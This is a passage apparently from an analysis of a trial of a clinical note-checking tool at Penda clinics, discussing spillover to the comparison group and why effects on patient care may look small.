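The comparison group may have improved too. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and one officer in the 2025 study noticed a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues who did not have it. Some officers in the trial's comparison group had probably used the tool until a few days before the trial. If they had learned from it, as the fall in first red alerts suggests, the difference between the groups would understate how much the tool helps officers who have never used it.

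The best-supported explanations are that failures were rare and most illnesses were mild, because the figures from both studies fit them without further assumptions. But the tool may have improved the notes much more than the care. A larger trial of the same kind would not quickly settle this. Penda could learn more from outcomes that are common and don't depend on what the officer writes, such as whether patients with high blood pressure have it under control six months later.
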